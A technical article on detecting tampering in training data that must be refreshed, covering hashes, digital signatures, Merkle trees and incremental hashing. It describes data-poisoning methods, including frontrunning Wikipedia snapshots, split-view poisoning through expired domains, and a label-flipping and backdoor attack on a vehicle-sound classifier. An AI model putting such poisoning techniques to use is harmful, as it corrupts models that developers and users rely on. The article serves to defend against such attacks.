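# Signing and Watermarking Training Data to Detect Tampering When the Data Must Keep Changing

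## What tampering with training data is, and why the data has to be renewed

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training data, such as labelled photographs, pages of web text or records of malicious software, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the model. Digital signatures and watermarks are two ways to detect such changes. Whoever assembles a dataset can sign its exact contents, which lets later users check that they are still the same. A watermark is a mark hidden in the data. Both are easiest to use on a dataset that never changes, but few useful datasets stay the same. Laws, software and attackers' habits change, and models trained on old examples do worse on new cases, so the people who train them keep adding, correcting and deleting records.

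### Where an attacker can reach the data

Tampering with a dataset means changing it without the approval of whoever is responsible for it. This is usually the curator, the person or organisation that assembles the dataset and vouches for it. Someone else can change a record in at least four places between its original source and the training run.

The earliest point at which an attacker can tamper with data is at its source, before the curator has collected it. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its text twice a month, at known times. An attacker who edits an article just before the snapshot can get the edit into the published copy before other editors undo it, a technique known as frontrunning. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its US and foreign partners, estimates that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

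An insider at the curator's organisation could tamper with the data. In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) gives the example of a data collector who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. Such a change may be too easy to detect, but Lohn also describes researchers who made almost invisible changes to photographs of frogs, left every label correct, and still caused the trained model to mistake planes for frogs.

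Attackers can also tamper with data when it is downloaded. For some of the largest image datasets, the curator publishes only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user fetches the pictures. When the registration of a domain lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. This is called split-view poisoning because the curator and the user see different content at the same address. The NSA estimates that an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it for roughly $1,000, and for as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a large collection of captioned images.

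Even after the files are on the developer's own storage, employees and intruders can change them before training starts or between training runs. Raw web crawls also have no original to compare a suspicious copy with, because no curator ever approved the pages.

Poisoning means placing data in a training set so that the trained model misbehaves. It overlaps with tampering, but either can happen without the other. Someone who buys an expired domain and changes the content a dataset links to does both. An employee who quietly deletes records to save disk space tampers with the dataset without poisoning it. A Wikipedia editor who inserts malicious text just before a snapshot is taken poisons the data but doesn't tamper with it, because the text was already there when the publisher approved the snapshot.

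### Unchanged, authentic, current and harmless

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if any bit of the file changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches it. A digital signature is a value the curator computes from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check who approved the file and that it has not changed since.

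Watermarks come in two kinds. A fragile watermark is designed to break when someone alters the data, so that the alteration can be detected. A traceable watermark has to survive editing, so that the owner can later detect it in a model trained on the data.

People often ask these tools for assurances that they cannot give. Four properties are worth keeping apart.

| Property | Question | Hash | Signature | Watermark |
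|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has the data changed since the curator approved it? | Yes, if the reference hash comes from a trusted place | Yes | Fragile marks only |
| Authenticity | Who approved it? | No help | Yes, while the key stays secret | Partly: knowing the secret mark supports a claim to the data |
| Freshness | Is this the latest version? | No help | Only if the curator also signs a date or version number, and the user knows which is the latest | No help |
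| Harmlessness | Is it safe to learn from? | No help | No help | No help |

Freshness is easy to overlook, but an attacker who cannot forge a signature can still hand over last year's signed copy, and its signature will be valid. Harmlessness is harder to guarantee. If a curator downloads the poisoned Wikipedia snapshot and signs it in good faith, the data will be intact, authentic and up to date, but a model trained on it will still learn what the attacker wanted. The NSA makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed records of where a picture or video came from. They help someone judge whether the item is authentic, but cannot by themselves establish that it is true.

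The NSA guidance takes its definition of integrity from a US intelligence lexicon, under which data on the move has integrity to the degree that it has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". Comparing hashes can show that the data changed, but not whether the change was expected.

### Drift, source change and refresh

Plenty of changes are expected, or at least innocent. Write X for the input a model receives and Y for the correct output. The probability of meeting a particular pair is then

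P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X),

and either factor can move over time.

Data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a reader whose interests stay the same while the range of available news articles shifts. Drift can also come from a change in how the data is collected. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) traces the sharpest yearly shift in three large web-text datasets to 2017, when Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three, widened the set of sites it visits. The number of distinct sites doubled in one dataset and tripled in the other two.

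Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now has a different correct output. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law, in which a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email. Until the end of 2024 the objection was formally invalid, because section 574b of the civil code required it to be in writing and signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025 "text form" has been enough, which includes email.

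Terminology varies. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) makes the same distinction with the same terms. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the terms "virtual" and "real" drift. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), most existing definitions count any change in P(X, Y) as concept drift. The NSA guidance classifies both kinds as data drift.

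The distinction matters for signing because the two kinds of drift require different changes to the dataset. After data drift, the old records are still correct, and the curator mostly has to add new ones. Concept drift makes some old records wrong, so the curator has to replace, delete or at least date them. Dating is sometimes the only right choice. A dispute from February 2024 still falls under the old version of section 574b, so a legal dataset needs both versions and the date the new one replaced the old.

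Source change means that the content at a web address has changed since a dataset recorded the address. It can result from a redesign, a correction, or a stranger buying the domain, and it need not reflect drift in the world. Curators also edit data deliberately by removing duplicates, fixing labels and cropping images. These edits are not tampering, because the responsible party approves them. A refresh is the set of additions, replacements and deletions that keeps a dataset current.

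### What happens to a model without a refresh

The decline is steepest in malware detection. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (none from 2015) and trained detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014. It scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, with 100 as a perfect score. A detector built with LightGBM, a common decision-tree method, scored 97.5 on held-out apps from the same two years, 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 on apps from 2018 onwards.

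The yearly scores behind those averages vary widely, and F1 depends on the proportion of malware in the test set, which the researchers could not hold steady. The miss rate does not depend on that proportion, and it rose from 1.7% of malware to 51% and then 64%. False alarms became slightly rarer, so an operator watching only for those would not have noticed the decline. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, report a similar fall in F1 for the same kind of detector, from 91.6 to 40.3 and then 35.7, but the two teams share members and drew on the same archive of apps, so this is only weak confirmation. Data in most other fields should age more slowly, because malware authors deliberately change their code to escape detection.

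In law, a single amendment can make training data out of date. Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions whose answers depend on amendments made after the tested models' training data ended. Without outside help, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome on 24% of them and ChatGPT-5.1 on 40%. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have done about as well. When the researchers supplied the version of the statute in force on the relevant date, both models scored between 83% and 87%.

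That last result suggests that giving the model current documents when it answers could replace renewing its training data. This works well for statutes, but the store of documents is itself a dataset that somebody has to keep current and protect from tampering. Retrieval is also not always enough. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions drawn from daily news and found that accuracy fell noticeably over time even when the models could look up articles.

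Recent models have the same gap in their knowledge. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, on the quarterly earnings per share of 50 US companies. The model was right 87% of the time for results published before its financial knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after the decline had levelled off. When the researchers gave it the financial documents and asked for a forecast instead, its error grew no more than that of an older control model. In this test, the model lacked recent facts but could still reason about companies.

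The measured size of such a drop depends partly on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about 26 months of scientific papers. Scores did not decline for papers published after the training cutoff when a language model wrote the questions, but they did when the same papers were turned into fill-in-the-blank questions. A benchmark that shows no decline is therefore weak evidence that a model has not become outdated.

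### What the older data is still good for

For web text in general the decline is gradual. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each year of web text and tested every model on every year. They measured excess loss,

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the prediction error of a model trained on year s and tested on year t. Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of some years being harder to predict than others. Excess loss rose smoothly with the gap between the years. It rose faster when the test year came after the training year, which is the situation of every model in use.

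The most thorough test of renewal is *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025). It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 114 releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time. The model started with 110 billion tokens (word fragments) from the first release and then received 113 updates, for a total of up to 440 billion tokens. For comparison, the study also trained seven models from scratch, about one for every two years of data, each on all the data available by then. Together these took 1.16 trillion tokens. The study measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better, relative to that of a reference model trained on everything up to July 2024.

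Updating on new data alone kept the model current at the expense of its past. On the month it had just learned, its perplexity was about 1% below the reference. On earlier months it was about 9% above, and on months still to come about 16% above. The remedy was to mix old data back in. If the budget for month t is B tokens, the new month supplies αB of them and each of the t − 1 earlier months supplies

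(1 − α)B / (t − 1).

Setting α to one half and lowering the learning rate from one update to the next nearly eliminated the forgetting. The model matched or beat the series of periodically retrained models on almost all the general web tests, with 2.6 times less computation.

Whether old data helps depends on the subject. Giving half the training budget to earlier months improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum. On the documentation of NumPy, a long-established numerical library, it cut the gap to the reference model from about 7% to 4%. On the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library that appeared only in 2016, the same mixture took the model from matching the reference to trailing it by 3%, and giving every month an equal share widened the gap to 13%. Much of the older data predates PyTorch. Old data also hurt predictions on StackOverflow, where programmers ask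 about current tools. These are all perplexity results, because accuracy tests did not give Li and colleagues a clear enough signal.

The case for recent data can be stronger when an expert has to label every new record. Thomas and colleagues simulated a fixed budget for labelling software vulnerabilities by root cause. Using it all on the latest year, instead of spreading it over all earlier years, raised accuracy on the following year by 2.6 percentage points on average. Even so, they advise against discarding old data and suggest sampling it less often as it ages.

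A refreshed dataset therefore mixes records that a curator may have signed years ago with records that nobody has vouched for yet. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls used to update six language models had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were known pages whose content might have changed. Five of the six models got better at questions about events after their original cutoff. Most of the benefit came in the first third of training, so the paper suggests short updates at regular intervals, which would require a curator to approve new data often.

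### Why the two aims collide

An integrity check flags every change as possible tampering, including the changes made when the data is refreshed. The size of a change does little to distinguish the two, because a careful poisoner would change very little and a legitimate update can also be small. Li and colleagues chose not to remove near-duplicate pages across months, partly because a page almost identical to last year's may contain updates to a few key facts.

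Between December 2024 and January 2025, for example, the rule on the form of an objection changed by a few words on the web page that carries section 574b. The January page therefore fails a check against a hash recorded in December, as it would if an attacker had rewritten those words. The NSA tells people who download a dataset to discard any file that fails its hash check, but the same guidance tells them to update their models regularly with current data. Someone who applied the download rule to this page would reject an attacker's edit, but would also reject the real change and keep training on the old law.

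## What a digital signature on a fixed dataset proves

If a dataset never has to change, any difference from the approved copy is a fault, and checking the signature will reveal it. Curators normally sign a short hash of the data instead of the data itself, so the reliability of this check depends on both the hash function and the signature scheme. An attacker can try to find different data with the same hash or to forge the signature.

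### Collisions and second preimages

The hash function, H, is usually SHA-256, which reduces a file of any practical size to 256 bits. There are far more possible files than 256-bit values, so some different files must have the same hash. Security depends on how hard such files are to find.

Second-preimage resistance is the property already described: nobody can feasibly find a different file M′ that matches the hash of a given file M. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, write each as an attacker's chance of success:

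Second preimage: Pr[ M′ ← A(K, M) : M′ ≠ M and H_K(M′) = H_K(M) ]

Collision: Pr[ (M, M′) ← A(K) : M′ ≠ M and H_K(M′) = H_K(M) ]

A is the attacker's algorithm, and K is a random public key that picks one hash function from a family. To find a second preimage, the attacker has to match the hash of a random file M that someone else supplies. Finding a collision is easier because the attacker may choose both files. The definition needs K because, for any single fixed function, some program prints a colliding pair, even if nobody knows how to write it. SHA-256 has no key, so the definition fits it only loosely.

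Jacobs and Daemen (2017), in *Computer Security*, give the example of Bob, who receives a finished contract for 300,000 euros and tries to construct one for 500,000 with the same hash, which requires a second preimage. If Bob had drafted the contract himself, he could have prepared both versions in advance, and any collision between them would have been enough.

A contributor who can make a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash could submit the harmless one, wait for the curator to sign the dataset, and then swap the files on a download server. Every later check would pass. When an attacker may have helped to write the data, the signature is therefore only reliable if the hash function is collision resistant, meaning that it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. In 2008 researchers carried out this kind of swap against MD5, an older hash function. They got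 a commercial certification authority to sign an ordinary website certificate, and the same signature was valid for a second certificate that would have let them vouch for any website.

Finding a collision in SHA-256 should take about 2^128 operations, against up to 2^256 for a second preimage. Collisions are easier to find because an attacker can hash many files and compare every pair. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012), a guideline from the US standards institute NIST, therefore rates a hash function used for signatures by its collision resistance. Even 2^128 operations are far more than an attacker can perform. The older SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits of collision resistance, and NIST disallowed it for signatures at the end of 2013, according to its *Hash Functions* page. A list of SHA-1 hashes will still catch disk errors and an outsider's edits,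 but it isn't reliable against contributors.

### What counts as a forgery

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Gen produces a public key pk and a secret key sk. Sign(sk, m) produces a signature σ on a message m. Verify(pk, m, σ) returns valid or invalid.

The standard definition of security comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. It gives the attacker a great deal of help. The attacker knows the public key and can ask the real signer to sign messages m₁, m₂, …, m_q, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The attacker then has to produce a new message m* and a signature σ* for it. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with feasible computing power,

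Pr[ Verify(pk, m*, σ*) = valid and m* ∉ {m₁, …, m_q} ]

is negligible. The new message may be nonsense. A scheme that passes this test rules out even a useless forgery, so it also rules out a forged signature on a dataset of the attacker's choice.

Goldwasser and colleagues justify letting the attacker choose messages with the example of notaries, who sign more or less whatever people bring them. Curators of public datasets do something similar when they sign collections that strangers have contributed to.

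The condition m* ∉ {m₁, …, m_q} matters for poisoning because it means the security guarantee doesn't cover bad content that an attacker persuades the real signer to sign. The result doesn't count as a forgery, and Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to passing around an authentic handwritten signature.

### Signing a dataset step by step

In practice, the curator and the user go through five steps:

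1. The curator hashes each record, or each file, together with its label.
2. The curator combines the hashes, either in a manifest, which is a list of the records with the hash of each, or in a Merkle tree, which reduces them to a single hash called the root.
3. The curator signs the manifest or the root with the secret key.
4. The curator publishes the signature, and makes the public key available through a channel that an attacker does not control.
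5. Before training, the user verifies the signature, recomputes all the hashes from the data on disk, and compares the result with what the curator signed. If anything differs, training does not start.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe an industry format in which a manifest lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. They designed the format for models, but the bundle can include datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the data. The signer can use an organisation's certificates, a bare key pair, or Sigstore, an open-source service that ties the signature to a login identity and creates the keys during signing.

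A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key matching the public key signed the data. *Security Considerations for ML-DSA* (Connolly, 2026) notes that no signature scheme can establish by itself whose key it is. An attacker who can replace a dataset on a download page can usually replace a public key on the same page, so the user needs a certificate or some other independent source for the key.

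A manifest is simple and works well for a few thousand files, but checking one record against the signature requires the whole list of hashes. With SHA-256 and a billion records, that list is 32 gigabytes. A Merkle tree needs only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, for the same check. Both methods require hashing all the data at least once. *Sentry* (2025), a system that checks signatures on graphics processors, treats this as a significant overhead for the largest datasets.

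### A tree of eight records

For example, a dataset might contain eight recordings of passing vehicles, d₀ to d₇, each stored with its label. The label of d₅ is "truck". The curator hashes each record to get the leaves L₀ to L₇, then hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left.

```
                    R
             /             \
          E                   F
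        /   \               /   \
      A       B           C       D
     / \     / \         / \     / \
    L0  L1  L2  L3      L4  L5  L6  L7
```

The construction below follows *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which specifies a public log for website certificates. The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single-byte prefixes.

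Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ dᵢ) for each i from 0 to 7

A = H(0x01 ‖ L₀ ‖ L₁), and likewise B from L₂ and L₃, C from L₄ and L₅, D from L₆ and L₇

E = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B) and F = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D)

R = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F)

The tree contains 15 hashes, and the curator signs only R. Now suppose that someone changes the label of d₅ from "truck" to "car".

| Level | Hashes that stay the same | Hashes that change |
|---|---|---|
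| Leaves | L₀, L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄, L₆, L₇ | L₅ |
| Pairs | A, B, D | C |
| Halves | E | F |
| Root | none | R |

The user's recomputed root no longer equals the signed one, so the check fails. Someone with the original tree can also find the altered record by working down from the top. E still matches, so the change is under F. D matches, so it is under C. L₄ matches, so it is in d₅. If the curator had corrected a mistake in d₅, the same four hashes would have changed, and the curator would have had to sign the new root.

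The tree also lets the curator prove that a particular record belongs to the signed set without sending the other seven. For d₅ the proof consists of three hashes: L₄, D and E. The user already has the record and the signed root, and computes

L₅ = H(0x00 ‖ d₅)

C = H(0x01 ‖ L₄ ‖ L₅)

F = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D)

R = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F)

and accepts if the result equals the signed R. The record's position determines whether each hash from the proof goes on the left or the right. In binary, 5 is 101. Reading from the right-hand digit, a 1 puts the hash from the proof on the left and a 0 puts it on the right, so L₄ goes on the left, D on the right and E on the left.

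An attacker might try to pass off a false record as d₅ by inventing three hashes that make the calculation end in R. If this worked, the last step either hashed something other than 0x01 ‖ E ‖ F and still got R, which is a collision, or it hashed the true E and F. If it used the true values, the same argument applies to F, then to C, and finally to L₅. Since the false record differs from the true one, at least one of these steps must involve a collision. Forging a proof is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision in H.

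### Why the prefixes differ

Without the bytes 0x00 and 0x01, the argument fails. An internal node such as C would be H(L₄ ‖ L₅), the hash of a 64-byte string. An attacker could present that string as a record, and its leaf hash would be C. Doing this with all four pairs would produce a fake dataset of four records, L₀ ‖ L₁ to L₆ ‖ L₇, with the same root as the real dataset of eight, so the curator's signature would be valid for it.

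These false records would look like random bytes, so they would be poor material for poisoning. They would still give the attacker a second preimage of the whole tree without any effort, and a system that relies on membership proofs would accept records that never existed. With the prefixes, the leaf hash of the false record is H(0x00 ‖ L₄ ‖ L₅), while C is H(0x01 ‖ L₄ ‖ L₅). The inputs differ, so only a collision could make the hashes equal. Laurie and colleagues also include the number of entries in what the log signs, which would reveal a four-record tree presented as an eight-record one even without the prefixes.

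### An attack on 48 labels

The vehicle example is based on an experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), which combines a poisoning attack with a design for a signed training pipeline. Dahme used about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, in six classes. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme trained a small neural network on spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. On clean data, the network classified 87.6% of test recordings correctly.

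In the label-flipping attack, Dahme relabelled some of the trucks in the training data as cars without changing the recordings. The attack success rate is the share of unaltered test trucks that the trained network classified as cars, averaged over three training runs.

| Labels changed | Share of dataset | Overall accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
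| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme's explanation for the steady accuracy is a simple bound. If an attack harms only one class, and that class makes up a share β of the data, then overall accuracy can fall by at most β:

ΔAcc ≤ β.

For trucks, overall accuracy drops by less than three percentage points, and the drop is smaller for rarer classes. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily mistake such a drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

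The bound is sound, but the measured numbers need some caution. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so 48 changed labels were about a quarter of the class, and the last row reports more changed labels than there were trucks to relabel. The accuracy figures are also odd, because if the clean network had recognised nearly every truck, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, yet the row for 48 labels shows no loss. Perhaps the clean network was already poor at recognising trucks, or chance gains on other classes offset the loss. The experiment shows that changing a few dozen labels can seriously damage a small network's performance on a rare class, but it is weak evidence for the exact size of the effect.

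Dahme also tried a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a small mark to the poisoned training examples so that the same mark will later trigger the error. With 48 poisoned examples, the network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars whether or not they carried the mark, so the changed labels alone caused the errors. But the backdoor attack also alters the spectrogram files, and a check that covers only labels could miss those changes.

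### Signing every stage

A curator who hashed only the audio files would have missed the label-flipping attack completely, since it left every recording unchanged. Dahme's leaf formula avoids this by covering everything the training program uses about a recording:

ℓᵢ = SHA-256( idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ(wav) ‖ hᵢ(feat) ).

Here idᵢ identifies the recording, yᵢ is its label, and the last two terms are the hashes of its audio file and its spectrogram. Changing a label, replacing a file or swapping the labels of two recordings changes at least one leaf and therefore the root. In Dahme's implementation, the training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the root does not match, whether the attacker changed one label or 48.

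The formula as printed has no prefix and no separators between fields. The missing prefix is probably harmless because a leaf's input is longer than the two hashes that go into an internal node. The missing separators could create ambiguity in a dataset with more classes, where the inputs for recording 7 with label 12 and recording 71 with label 2 would both begin with 712. Fixed-length fields would prevent this.

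A single signature just before training would not protect the earlier steps, because the curator might sign labels that someone had already altered. Dahme therefore has each stage of the pipeline sign its output, from the raw recordings through the labels and spectrograms to the division into training and test sets. The next stage verifies that signature before using the data. If an intruder edits the label file between two stages, the signature check fails and shows where the change happened.

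Dahme chose ML-DSA-65 for the signatures, one of three variants of a scheme that NIST standardised in 2024. A large quantum computer could break widely used schemes such as Ed25519 and ECDSA, but ML-DSA rests on lattice problems that experts believe even such a computer could not solve. According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), ML-DSA is also meant to prevent an attacker from producing even a second valid signature on a message the signer has already signed, which is a stronger property than the one defined above. An ML-DSA-65 public key is 1,952 bytes and a signature is 3,309. One signature on a root takes negligible space, but signing each of the 9,600 recordings separately would add about 32 megabytes.

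Dahme justifies the choice by arguing that an attacker could archive signed manifests today and forge new ones once quantum computers arrive. The danger is real for data that people will rely on for decades, but the attacker doesn't need an archive. As Connolly explains, the attacker could forge signatures under any old public key that people still trust. Dahme also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, which would help because a forger could not insert a manifest among the log's earlier entries.

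Dahme's tree uses SHA-256, which is weaker than the ML-DSA-65 signature scheme it is paired with. When someone signs a hash instead of the full content, NIST asks for a hash function as strong as the signature scheme. For ML-DSA-65, that means 192 bits of collision resistance and a hash of at least 384 bits. SHA-256 provides 128 bits of collision resistance, which is still ample in practice but limits the extra security from ML-DSA-65's larger signatures. SHA-384 would match ML-DSA-65, and the smaller ML-DSA-44 would match SHA-256.

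### What a valid signature leaves open

Data poisoned before signing gets a valid signature, as with the Wikipedia snapshot signed in good faith. Dahme lists a compromised labelling contractor among the possible attackers. Under the proposed design, that contractor would sign its own output, so 48 false labels would arrive with a valid signature. Dahme goes too far in concluding that only cryptographic controls are reliable against these attacks. According to Dahme's own comparison of defences, checking accuracy class by class would also catch the label-flipping attack, and it would work whether the labels changed before or after signing.

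The security definition assumes that the signing key stays secret. A thief who has the key can sign anything, and those signatures are mathematically as valid as the curator's. An attacker who controls the signing computer may not need to copy the key to do this.

A signature also does not prove that the data is true or that a model learned from it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a Merkle root as binding the trainer to the exact dataset used, but acknowledges that its system establishes the integrity of records, not the correctness of the training.

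Defenders of signing can accept all of this and still argue that it helps. Anyone who can write to unsigned data before training can tamper with it unnoticed. Signing limits this to attackers who act before the data is signed or obtain a key. In Dahme's pipeline, if someone breaks into the storage system after the labelling stage and changes a label, the signature check will fail. The remaining suspects are the people who could influence the labels before signing and those who had access to the key.

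A signature also records who approved the data, and the signer cannot easily deny it later, a property NIST calls non-repudiation. If an investigator finds false labels in a batch, the signature identifies the organisation that approved it, and the other batches it signed are the obvious ones to check next. That organisation may not be the attacker, since a contractor can sign false labels in good faith.

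A public log can also help signers detect stolen keys. Signing through Sigstore adds an entry to an append-only log, and the project page on PyPI advises signers to monitor this log for signatures they did not make. This can reveal a theft only if someone is monitoring the log, and perhaps only after users have trained on the data.

How precisely a signature identifies who signed the data depends on how the organisation assigns its keys. If twenty employees share one key, a signature shows only that one of them, or someone who stole the key from one of them, signed the data. Separate keys for each person and stage identify the signer much more precisely, but the organisation then has more keys to protect. Adding records also gives attackers a new opportunity, because people have to collect, label and approve the new data before anyone can sign it.

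## How to sign a dataset that keeps changing

The simplest method is to treat every refresh as a new dataset. The curator hashes all the data again, signs the hash and publishes the new version next to the old one. Each snapshot is then protected as well as a fixed dataset would be.

The user loses the connection between snapshots. Suppose the January and February versions both have valid signatures. The curator may have corrected 200 labels in between, or an intruder may have changed 48 others on the curator's disks just before the February signing. The signatures don't show which happened. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) points out that a hash of a whole file gives a one-bit answer, match or no match. To find out what changed, the user needs complete copies of both versions.

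The curator could sign each update instead. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) explains why the company rejected this approach for a system that sends configuration data to its servers. A server that has missed m updates must verify m signatures to catch up, and checking a stored copy requires every signature since the original version. Facebook wanted to sign a short hash of the whole database that it could update using only the old hash and the change.

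### Incremental hashing

Bellare, Goldreich and Goldwasser (1994), in *Incremental Cryptography*, set out this idea and gave a hash function that achieves it. Split the data into n blocks and read each block M[i] as a number. The public description of the function contains a random element gᵢ for each position, all from a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute (given g and gˣ, nobody can feasibly find x). The hash is

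H(M) = g₁^(M[1]+1) · g₂^(M[2]+1) · … · gₙ^(M[n]+1),

where adding 1 keeps the exponents from being zero. To replace block j with a new block m, the curator computes

H(M′) = H(M) · gⱼ^−(M[j]+1) · gⱼ^(m+1).

The middle factor cancels the old block, and the last factor inserts the new one. This takes two exponentiations, however large the dataset is. The curator then signs the new hash with any ordinary signature scheme. Finding a collision is about as hard as computing discrete logarithms.

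Hashing from scratch is slow because it takes one exponentiation per block, and the function allows only replacements. Goldreich (2003) notes that in 1995 the same three researchers published signature schemes for a wider range of edits.

A more serious weakness, which Bellare and colleagues found themselves, is that the update trusts whatever old block it reads from storage. They call the resulting attack a substitution attack. With a dataset of one block it goes like this:

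1. The curator signs the block 10, whose hash is g^11.
2. An intruder changes the stored block to 17.
3. The curator replaces the block with 12. The update reads 17 as the old value and computes g^11 · g^−18 · g^13 = g^6.
4. The curator signs g^6, which is the hash of the block 5.

The curator believes the signature covers 12, but it is valid for 5. An intruder who knows which update is coming can choose the false block to get a signature on a particular value. Rehashing all the data before each update would reveal the tampering, but it would take the time the method is supposed to save.

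### Updating only part of a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree lets the curator check the old record without rehashing the others. To replace d₅ in the eight-record tree, the curator first uses L₄, D and E to confirm that the stored d₅ leads to the signed root. This check fails if an intruder has altered d₅. The curator then recomputes L₅, C, F and R from the new record and the same three hashes.

Bellare and colleagues rejected trees because the curator has to store all the internal hashes, which in their setting took about twice as much space as the data. Training records are usually much longer than a hash, so the objection is weaker here. A tree over about a billion (2^30) records takes up 69 gigabytes. If the records average 10 kilobytes, the dataset is about 11 terabytes and the tree adds 0.6% to its size.

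Suppose the curator of this dataset replaces 2% of the records each month, at random positions. That is 21.5 million new leaves. A node k levels above the leaves covers 2^k records and keeps its old hash only if none of them changed, which has probability 0.98^(2^k). The expected number of internal hashes to recompute is therefore

Σ 2^(30−k) · (1 − 0.98^(2^k)), for k from 1 to 30.

Only 4% of the nodes just above the leaves change. Eight levels above the leaves, each node covers 256 records and more than 99% of the nodes change, but that level has far fewer nodes.

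| Work | Hash computations |
|---|---|
| New leaves | 21.5 million |
| Internal nodes above them | 124.9 million |
| Whole update | about 146 million |
| Rebuilding the tree from scratch | about 2,147 million |

Checking the old records first would double the computation needed for the update. If the replaced records were next to each other instead, for example because the curator sorts records by source, the update would need only about 43 million hashes.

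Either way, the computation is small. A processor core that computes five million short hashes per second would finish the random update in half a minute and the leaves and internal nodes of a full rebuild in seven minutes. Reading the records takes longer, but the update requires reading only 215 gigabytes, compared with 11 terabytes for a full rebuild. A user who wants to verify a complete copy before training still has to read all of it.

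Deciding which of the 21.5 million changes to sign takes the most work. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 60,000 hours a month, or full-time work for some 370 people. Random checks don't help much against a small attack. If 48 of the changes were malicious, the number of labels in Dahme's smallest attack, a reviewer who looked at 10,000 random changes would have a 2.2% chance of seeing even one.

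A stored tree at least gives reviewers an exact list of changed records. Ali and Cassioli narrow the list to individual cells by hashing each cell of a table together with its column name and row number. A comparison then identifies the "label" column of row 412, not just row 412, so a reviewer could notice that a refresh meant to update the text had also altered labels. In tests on synthetic tables of 50 rows, the method found every changed cell, but building the tree took 4 to 30 times as long as with one leaf per row. The method also needs the old tree, or an authentic copy of the old data from which to rebuild it.

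### Adding and subtracting records

Some curators may not want to store a tree. In *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*, Bellare and Micciancio (1997) proposed hashing each record separately with an ordinary hash function and combining the results with a reversible operation. To replace a record, the curator takes out its old hash and puts in the new one.

XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit, is a fast and reversible way to combine hashes, but it is insecure. An attacker can prepare two versions of a few hundred records and work out which version of each to use so that the combined hash matches a chosen target. This requires solving a system of linear equations, which a computer does almost instantly. Bellare and Micciancio showed that multiplication or addition in a suitable group avoids this problem, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard and that the underlying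 hash behaves like a random function.

LtHash, one of their constructions, turns each record into a long list of numbers and adds the lists position by position. Facebook's version uses 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, 2 kilobytes in total, and discards anything above 65,535. If h is the list for one record, correcting the label of recording 5 looks like this:

LtHash(D′) = LtHash(D) − h(5, recording, "truck") + h(5, recording, "car").

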